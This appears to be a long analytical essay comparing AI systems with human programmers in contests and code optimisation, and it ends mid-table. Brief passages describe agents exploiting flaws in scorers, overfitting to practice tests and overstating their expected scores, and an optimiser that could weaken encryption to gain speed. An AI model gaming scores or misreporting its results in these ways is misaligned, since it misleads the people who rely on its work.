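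Search can raise a model's score as much as training does. The smaller of Ginsburg's two contest models scored 130 points on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems before specialist training and 291 after. With the GenCorrect search, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, with no further change to its weights.

### A narrow defeat and a narrow win in 2025

In July 2025 an OpenAI model competed in AtCoder's heuristic final, which gave contestants ten hours for one problem. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as comparable to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The model worked without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

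Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, beat the model by about 9.5%. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as 1,812,272,558,909 and 1,654,675,725,406. The model led for most of the contest, as Understanding AI notes, and Dębiak overtook it near the end. One contest can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the model found good ideas quickly and then had trouble improving on them. Dębiak was tired, having hardly slept during three days of competitions.

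Two months later, AI did slightly better than the best people at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), an algorithm contest for university teams of three. Teams had 300 minutes to solve 12 problems (CPHOF, 2025). The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, one of them with two minutes left (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's solved ten. According to the South Korean journalist 안 in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, both AI systems solved problem C, which no human team solved.

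The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) adds that GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems OpenAI solved, and that an experimental model solved the other after nine submissions. The contest could not show a wide margin, since nobody can beat a team that solves 11 of 12 problems by more than one problem. The next finals have no result yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave their date as November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

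### ALE-Agent and the apple machines

An AI system first won one of AtCoder's heuristic contests in December 2025. The system, ALE-Agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 human participants in a four-hour contest. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the agent used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write many programs in parallel. It summarised what happened when they ran and used those lessons to write the next batch. It called the two models 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute, and the run cost about $1,300.

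ALE-Agent made its first submission halfway through the contest and immediately took first place. It then traded the lead with a programmer called yosupo before taking it for the last time after about two and a half hours.

The problem was to plan 500 steps of production. Some machines made apples, others built the machines that made apples, and so on up several levels. The program had to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order. Contestants usually start such a problem with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step, but a simple version can produce a very poor plan here.

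Suppose 12 turns remain and a player can buy one of two machines. (The numbers are invented and leave out prices and upgrades.) The first makes one apple every turn, for a total of 12. The second builds a new apple machine every turn, so it yields no apples on the first turn, one on the second and two on the third, for a total of 66 after 12 turns. A greedy method that counts only the next turn's apples will choose the first machine. ALE-Agent's program used an idea that Sakana AI calls "Virtual Power", which values idle machines as if they were already working. This lets a greedy method choose the second machine before it has produced anything.

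The program then improved its plan by simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes and keeps those that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that lower the score. The usual rule accepts a loss of d points with probability

e^(−d/T)

where T, called the temperature, starts high and falls. A change that costs 10 points has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 20 and a 0.7% chance when T is 2.

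The simplest changes alter one step of the plan or swap two. But small changes rarely turn a plan built around one family of machines into one built around another, because the plans in between are worse than either. ALE-Agent's program therefore also made three kinds of larger change, which used the greedy method to rebuild a large part of the plan at once. Sakana AI found in its analysis that these larger changes contributed significantly to the final score.

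ALE-Agent went beyond what the problem's writer expected, but at least one person had gone in much the same direction. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) presents the virtual-power idea as a replacement for the standard methods. According to Sakana AI's own analysis, however, the program followed the same basic approach as a human contestant's, a greedy method followed by annealing. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had not foreseen the clever form of annealing that the agent found, but he thought people were still better at the greedy part, which includes virtual power. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, pointed out that yosupo's program also changed large parts of the plan at once.

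Nochide had expected language models to struggle because he thought the problem demanded insight from experiments. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs. He attributed the agent's success to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning, an advantage he said people don't have.

ALE-Agent was still far from the best overall. It had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, according to CNews, and its rating after the win was 2592, which placed it 66th among active users. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists eijirou, one of the human finalists, at 3281. Poor results don't lower a rating in these contests, so a few bad days can't explain ALE-Agent's lower rating. The four-hour limit probably helped it win, since Iwata said that its speed at writing and optimising programs had been especially useful in short contests. It also wasn't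 clearly cheaper than a human, since a top programmer charging $200 an hour would cost $800 for four hours.

### The 2026 finals

In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour human contestants, according to Understanding AI, and gave contestants two days to work on it.

The problem, as 안 describes it, concerned stage lighting. Each contestant's program placed mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a stage of 20 by 20 squares to produce 100 required brightness values, such as 0.214 and 0.731. The program could change the parts only 200 times, or twice per value on average, so it could not rebuild the stage for each value. A good program had to find a layout in which a few small changes could produce many different brightnesses.

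A human contestant briefly led on the second day, but the AI finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human's score. These figures come from 안. AtCoder's contest page gives the rules and prizes but no scores.

The organisers choose the scoring formula, so a score seven times as high doesn't mean the program is seven times as good. If the formula rewards precision steeply, an average error of 0.001 could earn seven times as many points as an error of 0.007, even if few people in a theatre would notice either. Dębiak's guess that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score is easier to interpret. If "a few" means three, people would need at least five days for what the AI did in two. That is a smaller lead than the sevenfold difference in score, but if he is right, it is still a wide margin on this problem.

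The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) gives the value of each problem, which can be set beside what The Decoder and 안 report about how the contest went:

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved within about an hour | Solved, by one finalist before the AI |
| B | 900 | Solved within about an hour | Solved |
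| C | 1,500 | Solved within about an hour | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved after nearly six hours and five wrong attempts | Nobody solved it |

The AI scored all 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300, which must have come from A, B and D, since no other combination without C or E gives that total. So at least one person solved a problem that held up the AI for three hours, while no human solved C, which the AI solved with little trouble. Some finalists may have preferred to spend their time on D because it was worth more. Even so, the results suggest that people and AI systems find different problems hard, which a total score doesn't show.

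Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In earlier contests the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation while answering, and said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems.

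The long effort on problems D and E may matter more than the final score. Dębiak said during the match that AI no longer either solved a problem quickly or was completely helpless. In 2025 the model lost its lead in the last hours of a ten-hour contest. A year later, after repeated failures, a system solved its hardest problem near the end of a seven-hour contest. If AI systems now make good use of extra hours, longer contests will not necessarily favour people.

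The rules also suited repeated attempts. AtCoder judged submissions during the algorithm contest, so contestants learned at once whether a program had passed. Each wrong attempt added five minutes to a time penalty that was used only to break ties, so the AI lost no points for its five failures on E. Human finalists could also resubmit, but a machine can write another complete program much faster.

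### How quickly the comparison aged

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, October 2025) compared 34 models with human contestants on 403 problems from 72 informatics olympiad contests. GPT-5 did better than about 82% of the contestants, and the best openly available model did better than about 60%. The paper concludes that GPT-5 still fell short of the top contestants, and its latest version, from July 2026, repeats this conclusion. That same month, OpenAI's system beat every finalist at AtCoder. A month later, Ginsburg's specialist system outscored the best human contestant on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics.

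Better models probably explain much of the change, but not all of it. The Decoder notes that another OpenAI system had already ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants at the olympiad in the summer of 2025, which put it at the 98th percentile. GPT-5's lower position in *LiveOIBench* came from different problems and a different set-up, and the gain from GenCorrect suggests that the set-up can matter a lot. A percentile describes a model together with its search, so the same model can rank as mediocre or exceptional depending on how much work it does before answering.

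More search doesn't always help, however. Zou and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that the stronger models tended to analyse the problem precisely instead of exploring too many approaches. Trial and error seems to work best when a model already has a good idea of what to try.

### How strong is the evidence?

The contest results are good evidence that these systems do more than recall stored answers. The AtCoder problems were new, and OpenAI's system had no internet access during the algorithm final. *LiveOIBench* also showed little sign of contamination. The results are therefore much better evidence of skill than SWE-bench scores.

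Algorithm contests, like SWE-bench, are limited to problems that somebody has already solved, because the organisers need a correct solution to judge the answers. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists a single writer, maroonrk, for all five problems. Writing a problem around an idea one already has is much easier than solving someone else's, so this takes little away from the victory over the finalists. But an algorithm contest can only show AI finding solutions faster or more often than people, and can't easily show it finding one beyond human reach. Heuristic contests can, because the problem writers don't know the best possible score.

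The two sides also had very different amounts of computation. heise reports that all the contestants in 2025 used identical hardware from AtCoder, but OpenAI's model presumably ran on other machines. The 2026 heuristic rules barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, when people need to sleep but a computer could keep searching if the organisers allowed it. A fairer match might give a finalist the same models and budget as the AI system. People in AtCoder's regular heuristic contests often use generative AI, within limits, so some of ALE-Agent's 804 opponents may have had AI help, though probably none of them called a model 20 times a minute.

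Unequal computation may not matter to an employer who can buy a better program in two days at an acceptable price, however many attempts the machine needed. It matters more for claims about skill and for predicting what similar results would cost elsewhere. ALE-Agent's cost is known, but The Decoder gives no figure for what OpenAI spent on its 2026 victory.

OpenAI also sponsored the finals in which it competed. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) includes OpenAI's message as sponsor, and the company was a sponsor again in 2026. There is little reason to suspect the scoring, because AtCoder ran the judging. In the heuristic division, AtCoder settled the final ranking on inputs it had not used during the contest, which also penalises a program tuned too closely to the earlier ones. A more serious concern is that a company can choose which contests to enter and which results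 to publicise. ALE-Agent's record is more informative in this respect, because Sakana AI entered it in one contest after another and its weaker results are public too.

The most important limit is that contests suit this kind of search unusually well. Each problem was small enough for one person to attempt in hours or days, a program could be run repeatedly without harm, and the score measured everything that counted towards winning. Much ordinary software work gives slower and less certain feedback. ALE-Agent made its 4,773 model calls in four hours. If each call had required a day's wait to see how customers reacted to the previous change, the same sequence would have taken 13 years.

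## Improving existing programs against a measured score

Some everyday programming gives feedback almost as quickly as a contest does. A company may have a working program that runs slowly or gives answers that could be better. Anyone can change it, check that it still works and measure any improvement. An AI can therefore search for better versions much as it does in a heuristic contest, except that it starts from existing code that people may have spent years improving.

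### The evolutionary loop

In 2023 DeepMind used reinforcement learning to build AlphaDev, which wrote assembly code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. DeepMind set up the task as a game in which each move added an instruction, and rewarded AlphaDev for code that was correct and fast. AlphaDev's routines for sorting up to five numbers became part of a widely used C++ library. They made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

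AlphaDev had to learn to write code from scratch. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models that can already program, so people can apply it to many more problems.

Suppose a program multiplies two large tables of numbers in 10 milliseconds, working in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory. AlphaEvolve starts with only this program in its store of candidates. It shows a language model a program from the store, and the model writes a change, such as using larger blocks. An automatic evaluator runs the new version, rejects it if the answers are wrong, and otherwise times it. If the new version takes 8 milliseconds, AlphaEvolve adds it to the store, where later versions can build on it. The loop continues until the budget runs out.

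A slower program with a different layout may have more room to improve than the fastest one, so it would be a mistake to always build on the fastest. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a version of the loop for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. This version draws on both the best programs in the store and a varied selection of others.

A rule AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines at Google recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaEvolve also divided up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model, better than experts had, which made the multiplication 23% faster on average. Both results are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but neither is a large improvement on what people had already achieved.

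A more recent result is in mathematics. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the schoolbook method has an ω of 3. Mathematicians have spent decades proving that smaller values are possible. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for such proofs. Each candidate program ran for about five hours, and each new one started from the best numbers its parent had found. The researchers then recalculated the result in exact fractions to rule out a false improvement caused by rounding.

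Few software projects have such a reliable check. Timings can mislead because a search that keeps the fastest of many measurements favours lucky ones. If timings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, the fastest of 100 identical programs will look about 5% faster than it is. Agents can also tune a program too closely to the examples they practise on, or exploit flaws in the scorer. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering tasks in software and computer-aided design, reports that practice scores can greatly overstate performance on unseen cases, and that agents predicted much higher scores than they got.

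The score may also leave out something important, such as security. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) concerns encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Weakening the encryption could make the program faster, which would improve a score based only on speed. The researchers therefore had to give AlphaEvolve enough of the program to improve, but not so much that it could change the security guarantees.

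### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best human result and the best possible result. Programmers can sometimes calculate the limit on a program's speed. Suppose a program has to read 4 gigabytes from memory, and the chip can read at most 4 terabytes a second. The program then needs at least a millisecond. If an expert's version takes 1.25 milliseconds, it runs at 80% of the limit, and no one can make it more than 1.25 times as fast.

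More generally, if the human program reaches a fraction h of the limit and the machine's program reaches a fraction m, the machine's program is m/h times as fast. Since m can't be more than 1, the machine's program can be at most 1/h times as fast as the human one.

| Human program's share of the limit | Largest possible speedup | Machine reaches 20% of the limit | Machine reaches 90% of the limit |
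|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times | Slower than the human program | 1.13 times as fast |
| 40% | 2.5 times | Slower than the human program | 2.25 times as fast |
| 10% | 10 times | 2 times as fast | 9 times as fast |

An excellent optimiser gains only 13% on a program that is already at 80% of the limit, and a poor optimiser gains little even on a bad program. A wide margin in program speed therefore requires both a stronger optimiser and a human result far from the limit. When the human result is already close to the limit, a machine could still have a wide margin in the time it takes to do the work, as in the earlier example of the delivery firm's van routes.

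*AsmEvo* (2026) shows how much the speedup depends on the starting code. The system rewrites compiled kernels for AMD's GPUs. It made 15 benchmark kernels 1.56 times as fast on average, but four kernels from a production library only 1.09 times as fast. One of those four became 1.31 times as fast, so the other three must have gained only 2% or 3% each. The system did better on a second set of four production kernels, three of which gained more than 10%.

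The possible gain is also smaller when only part of a program can be improved. If a kernel takes up 10% of a program's running time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole program takes 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 of its former time, which makes it only 1.1 times as fast. AlphaDev's gain on long lists is small because its routines do only a small part of the sorting.

However, these limits depend on the method, so a program with little room for tuning could still gain a lot from a new idea. The one-millisecond limit above holds only if the program needs all 4 gigabytes. If somebody finds a method that needs half as much data, the limit falls to half a millisecond, and the expert's program is at 40% of the limit instead of 80%.

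### Rebuilding published research

An AI agent using the model Muse Wonder 1.0 found an idea of this kind in a test from *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The task involved a system that lets someone look up an entry in a database without the server learning which one. In the original program, each reply included a correction value for every group of entries, although the user needed only one. Requesting only that value would have revealed information about the user's previous lookup to the server. The agent replaced all the correction values with two checksums, from which the user could recover the right one. The technique comes from disk arrays, which use it to rebuild two failed disks. Most agents beat the original program, but no other successful agent shrank the lookup by nearly as much.

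*FrontierCS 2* contains 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science. For all but one, the researchers took a paper's released code, deleted the part that implemented the paper's main contribution, and asked agents to write something better. Each agent had five hours and could submit changes for a practice score as often as it liked. To pass, its final version had to beat the original code on every measure and every workload, including some the agent had never seen.

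Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 12 agents, passing 28 tasks (58%). Every other agent passed fewer than half, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed.

The pass rate is strict in one respect, because a program that is much better overall still fails if it falls short on one measure. Most of the runs that beat the authors' overall score failed for this reason. But a program can also pass with a small improvement. In a task about generating video, the new program had to take no more than 0.96 times as long as the original, with picture quality about the same. A 4% saving is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that an AI could surpass human programmers by a wide margin.

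The agents also had help that the original researchers did not. The deleted functions were still named in the code, and the rest of the program still called them, so an agent knew where the improvement belonged and roughly what it had to do. The models may also have seen some of the papers or their code in training. Recalling the original code exactly would only match the original score, which isn't enough where the threshold requires a saving, but it would give an agent an excellent starting point.

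Released research code may also fall short of the best its authors could write. Researchers usually need to show that their method beats earlier ones, and once they have done so, they have little reason to spend another month making it 4% faster. Some of the agents' wins may therefore come from doing work that the researchers chose not to do.

That explanation doesn't fit every win. One task was to design a circuit that picks the most urgent data packet in a network switch. The original design had to check each counter it read from memory against recent changes. Gemini 4 Argon's design did most of that check while waiting for the memory to respond. Claude Opus 5.5 moved the counters out of memory into registers, which a circuit can read immediately, and updated a whole level of counters at once. Both designs handled more operations per second than the original at every size tested. One would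 expect changes like these from a good hardware engineer. Only one other agent passed the task.

### Expert solutions to scientific problems

The highest reported success rate against experts comes from a study of 100 scientific coding tasks. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and hidden tests compared the result with an expert's solution. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent had one run per task, so chance could easily explain the difference between 86 and 81, but not between 86 and 61.

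Of Claude's 86 wins, 72 were by more than five points, but EconoTimes doesn't explain how much a point is worth. It also doesn't name the study or describe how the experts produced their solutions. The 86 wins would be very strong evidence of a machine advantage if leading specialists had spent months on each solution, but would mostly show that Claude is good at improving rushed work if scientists had written the solutions quickly to finish a paper.

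*FrontierCS 2* mostly uses code that papers' authors released as its expert references, while *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) builds its references by reproducing methods. Its researchers treat the resulting score as a point of comparison, not as an upper limit. That seems right, because a faithful reproduction shows what a known method achieves, and an expert who kept working might well do better.

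Agents have mostly beaten published results by smaller margins, though the models were older. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents from early 2026 improved on published methods by averages of 4.4% to 10.4% across 20 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, but it gained 64.4% on one benchmark and 46.4% on another. Without those two, its average would be about 5.4%.

On *NatureBench*, a set of 90 machine learning tasks from papers in the *Nature* family of journals, the best agent matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. *MLExpert* (2026) reports higher figures for newer models on ten of these tasks. GLM-5.3 matched or beat the published result on nine and beat it by more than 10% on five. Ten tasks are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and they may be easier than the rest, but the newer models appear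 to be better.

### Large speedups from weak starting points

A large speedup is easy to misread as a large lead over people. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave 16 agents eight hours each to speed up 32 scientific programs, most of them adapted from supercomputing competitions. The agents could change the code, the compiler settings and the software the programs relied on. These are some of the results:

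| Agent | Average share of running time saved | Tasks at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 13 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 might have come closer to first place if its provider's safety system had not stopped three of its runs, which counted as failures. It saved 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

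All of these savings are relative to the program the agent started with, not to a version that an expert had optimised. When Liu and colleagues used better build and run settings as the baseline, without changing the code, the agents' scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so the agents did more than correct careless settings. But a good performance engineer would also do more than that, and might double the speed of most of these programs in eight hours too.

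The scoring formula can also understate differences between the fastest programs. A program that takes time T, when the original took time B, earns 1 − T/B. A program twice as fast as the original earns 0.5, one ten times as fast earns 0.9, and one twenty times as fast earns 0.95. If an expert achieved a tenfold speedup and a machine achieved a twentyfold one, the machine's program would be twice as fast as the expert's but would score only 0.05 higher.

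The hardest part of this work may be finding changes that help only in combination. One change made a program 1.01 times as fast by itself but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. A search that tests changes one at a time would probably discard it. People make the same mistake, but a machine can test many more combinations.

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found smaller speedups in *BOXBOX*. They chose 100 real projects that looked as if they could run faster, and avoided well-known software that people had already worked on heavily. On the 50 projects used for the final test, the best method made programs 1.70 times as fast in four hours, compared with 1.44 times for an agent with an ordinary, fixed harness. The best method did better by letting the agent rewrite its own harness during the task.

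Tan and colleagues found these projects by searching GitHub for activity by coding agents, so AI may have written part of the slow code. An AI that speeds up such a program may not have outperformed a human programmer.

### Equal time and equal tools

To show a wide margin, a study would have to compare agents with strong programmers who were trying to get the best possible score. Most of the references above were not produced that way. For example, *FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 957 places where scientific software ran slowly, each with a fix written by an expert. A maintainer who makes a function three times faster in an afternoon usually moves on to the next problem, so the fix shows what was good enough. An agent that beats it by 20% may only have worked on it for longer.

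Production GPU kernels are harder to improve, because slow ones cost companies a lot of money and specialists already compete to speed them up. *FastKernels* (2026) describes a contest that gave teams 13 weeks to optimise five kernels and scored entries against expert kernels from FlashInfer, a library for running language models. The developers of one agent, AKO, claim that it beat the expert kernels in 9 of 10 categories. This is more impressive than a large speedup on neglected code, but it is the developers' own claim. *FastKernels* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the reported results of a different agent, KernelAgent.

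People also did a lot of the work behind such results. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes how people and agents divided the work on one contest entry. People chose the goal and the rules for accepting a change, built the testing tools and collected reference code. When progress stalled, they switched to a different model or had several agents debate the problem. The agents wrote the kernels and suggested many of the experiments. Because the team's result came from people using AI, it doesn't show what the agents could have done alone. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), a study of factory scheduling, usefully marks which runs were autonomous and lists what people contributed to the others.

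If programmers may use the same agents, the question becomes whether a programmer adds anything to what the agent does alone. A programmer with Claude Opus 5.5 can always submit what it produces, so in principle they can do worse than it only by wasting time or rejecting a good change. At the moment, people who choose the goals and notice when an agent is stuck still seem to add a good deal.

Judging by the AtCoder finals, programmers without AI help would probably not catch up with AI on small problems with a clear score if given equal time. On larger jobs, the evidence is mixed even when AI only has to beat work that people have already finished. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to build parts of an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5 pretrained a better language model than the human baseline using about half the computation. In a later stage of training it only matched the baseline,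 as each model solved 18 tasks that the other failed.

*FrontierCS 2* could be made fairer without much difficulty. The researchers could invite the papers' authors back, tell them exactly which measures count, and give them the same five hours and practice scores that the agents had. Authors who had never tried to reduce memory use would probably overtake the agents on many of the 28 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 passed. If they were still behind after another week, that would be good evidence of a wide margin, at least on those tasks.

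Many companies don't need to know how that test would turn out, because most software has never had a performance specialist look at it. A business with a slow reporting program is unlikely to hire one, so an agent that doubles the program's speed overnight is doing work that probably wouldn't have been done otherwise. The agent's advantage over the programmers available to the business could be very large even if the best specialists could match it.

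## Specialist training compared with general training

Claude Opus 5.5 and most of the other agents in those tests are generalist models. If training focused on software made a model much better at programming than broad training does, a specialist model should be able to beat them.

A developer can specialise a model's training data by using mostly code and text about code. It can specialise the reinforcement learning by rewarding the model mainly for programming tasks. It can also specialise the harness by building tools for one kind of programming and training the model to use them. Few models are narrow in every respect. Cursor specialised Composer 2 in all these ways but started from another developer's general base model.

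The case for specialising is that computing budgets are limited, so training on medical questions uses computation that could have gone into training on debugging. But programming also draws on reading, mathematics and knowledge of the program's subject, which favours general training. AlphaZero could learn chess without outside knowledge because the rules contain everything a player needs, whereas writing a payroll program requires knowledge of tax law as well as Python.

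### Training a contest specialist

The strongest evidence for specialising comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA's contest models, because Ginsburg and colleagues report what each stage of training added. The researchers collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from programming websites. They packaged each problem with its tests and dropped problems whose tests rejected known correct solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, then repeatedly wrote out its reasoning and a program for these problems, as examples for the contest models to learn from.

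The smaller contest model, Nano-CC, has 30 billion weights and was trained on 1.2 million of these worked examples. The larger one, Ultra-CC, has 550 billion weights and was trained on about 478,000. In some examples the teacher improved an earlier solution, which prepared the models for the repeated revision in GenCorrect. Nano-CC then went through reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that got full marks and 0 for anything else. The team skipped this stage for Ultra-CC, partly because it would have cost too much.

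The results are for a single attempt at each problem. The olympiad column gives the share of the 600 available points, and LiveCodeBench Pro is another collection of contest problems.

| Model | Informatics olympiad 2025 | ICPC finals 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model before specialist training | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After fine-tuning on worked examples | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
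| After reinforcement learning (Nano-CC) | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Larger model before specialist training | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| After fine-tuning (Ultra-CC) | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, another general model | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the smaller model's improvement. When the researchers tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, the olympiad score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9% in 30 steps. Other developers have used a short fine-tuning stage and got most of their gains from reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's team suspects that the model's long answers, some of more than 200,000 tokens with a single reward at the end, made it hard for the model to learn which steps had helped.

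The specialists did not overtake the best general models. GLM-5.2 beat both specialists on all three sets of problems, and the teacher beat both on the olympiad and the ICPC finals. The specialist training seems mostly to have copied a general model's skill into other models. That is very useful, since Nano-CC uses only 3 billion of its weights for each token and so takes little compute to run, but it isn't evidence that specialising takes a model further than broad training can.

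Specialist training also helped the larger, stronger model much less, adding 5.2 points to its olympiad score compared with 26.8 for the smaller model. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the larger model had less of this training, but a general model that already programs well presumably has less to learn from more examples of the same kind.

A fairer test would compare a specialist and a generalist of the same size. An NVIDIA generalist described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) nearly allows this, because it comes from the same pretrained model as Nano-CC. Its later training covered mathematics, science, following instructions and office-style tool use as well as code. In tests by Ginsburg and colleagues, it scored 37.2% on the olympiad problems and 45.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro, while Nano-CC scored 48.5% and 71.6%. Concentrating on contests therefore appears to help a lot at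 a fixed size, but Nano-CC came out six months later, and part of its lead may come from a better teacher.

### Separating training from search

Nano-CC's total on the olympiad problems rose from 130 points to 280 after fine-tuning, then to 291 after reinforcement learning and 468 with GenCorrect. GenCorrect's search accounts for 177 of the 338 points gained, slightly more than half.

That way of dividing the credit depends on the order of the stages, so it helps to see what search does for the model without specialist training. Olympiad problems consist of subtasks that earn separate points. Ginsburg and colleagues also give the score from taking the best result on each subtask across 200 attempts:

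| | One attempt | Best of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before specialist training | 130 | 272 |
| After specialist training | 291 | 461 |

Making 200 attempts raised the original model's score nearly as much as all the specialist training did. The two gains roughly add together, but neither method alone brought the score near the 438.3 points needed for a gold medal.

A contestant can't submit 200 programs, because the olympiad allows only 50 per problem. GenCorrect gets round this by generating up to 200 candidates in each of five rounds and submitting ten from each round. To avoid wasting submissions on near-copies, it starts with a candidate that looks good on a rough local check, then keeps adding the candidate c with the largest value of

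the minimum of 1 − sim(c, z) over all candidates z already chosen

where sim measures how similar two candidates are. If one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match among those already chosen and another has 0.3, GenCorrect picks the second. It then groups every remaining candidate with the most similar of the ten, and submits the best-looking program from each group. The judge's scores on the subtasks go into the instructions for the next round.

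The larger model, Ultra-CC, gained more from this feedback. After one round it trailed Nano-CC 344 points to 361, but after five rounds it led 502 to 468. On the ICPC problems, where the judge gives no partial credit, both models soon stopped improving. Search works better when the score shows which part of a program is wrong.

Gold-medal performance doesn't require contest-specific training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model. They generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose among the groups.

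### The 2026 informatics olympiad

For the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA's team retrained Ultra-CC on examples from GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4%. They then stored the model's weights at lower precision and changed how it generated text. These changes lowered the single-attempt score to 52.8% but made the model 3.7 times as fast, which allowed it to make more attempts.

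They also increased the final round to 1,000 candidates. The model wrote programs that generated test inputs, and the harness selected ten candidates to submit by running every candidate on 100 of these inputs.

The system worked during the actual contest with the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also gives 498.27 as the score of the winner, Xu Qiwen, who finished ahead of nearly 400 other contestants.

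This is a remarkable result, but a lead of 37 points is not obviously a wide margin. The system used up to 760 GPUs, and the olympiad's organisers did not supervise the run. After the contest, the researchers repeated the run five times with the standard version of GenCorrect. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one fell just short of Xu's. Xu might also have closed the gap with a few more hours, though nobody has tested this.

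The result doesn't show that specialist training was necessary either. Running GLM-5.2 in the same harness with the same number of GPUs would test this. GLM-5.2 did better than the retrained Ultra-CC on a single attempt and wrote answers of about the same length, so it might well have matched Ultra-CC in the harness.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI had already published a comparison in which a more general model outperformed a specialized one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems to produce o1-ioi. For the 2024 informatics olympiad, engineers also designed a search strategy by hand. It split each problem into subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped the programs by their outputs on test inputs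 written by the model, and ranked the groups with a formula tuned on earlier olympiads.

The later model, o3, had no strategy designed for the olympiad. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

| System | Rating on Codeforces | 2024 olympiad, 50 submissions per problem | 2024 olympiad, 10,000 submissions per problem |
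|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | | |
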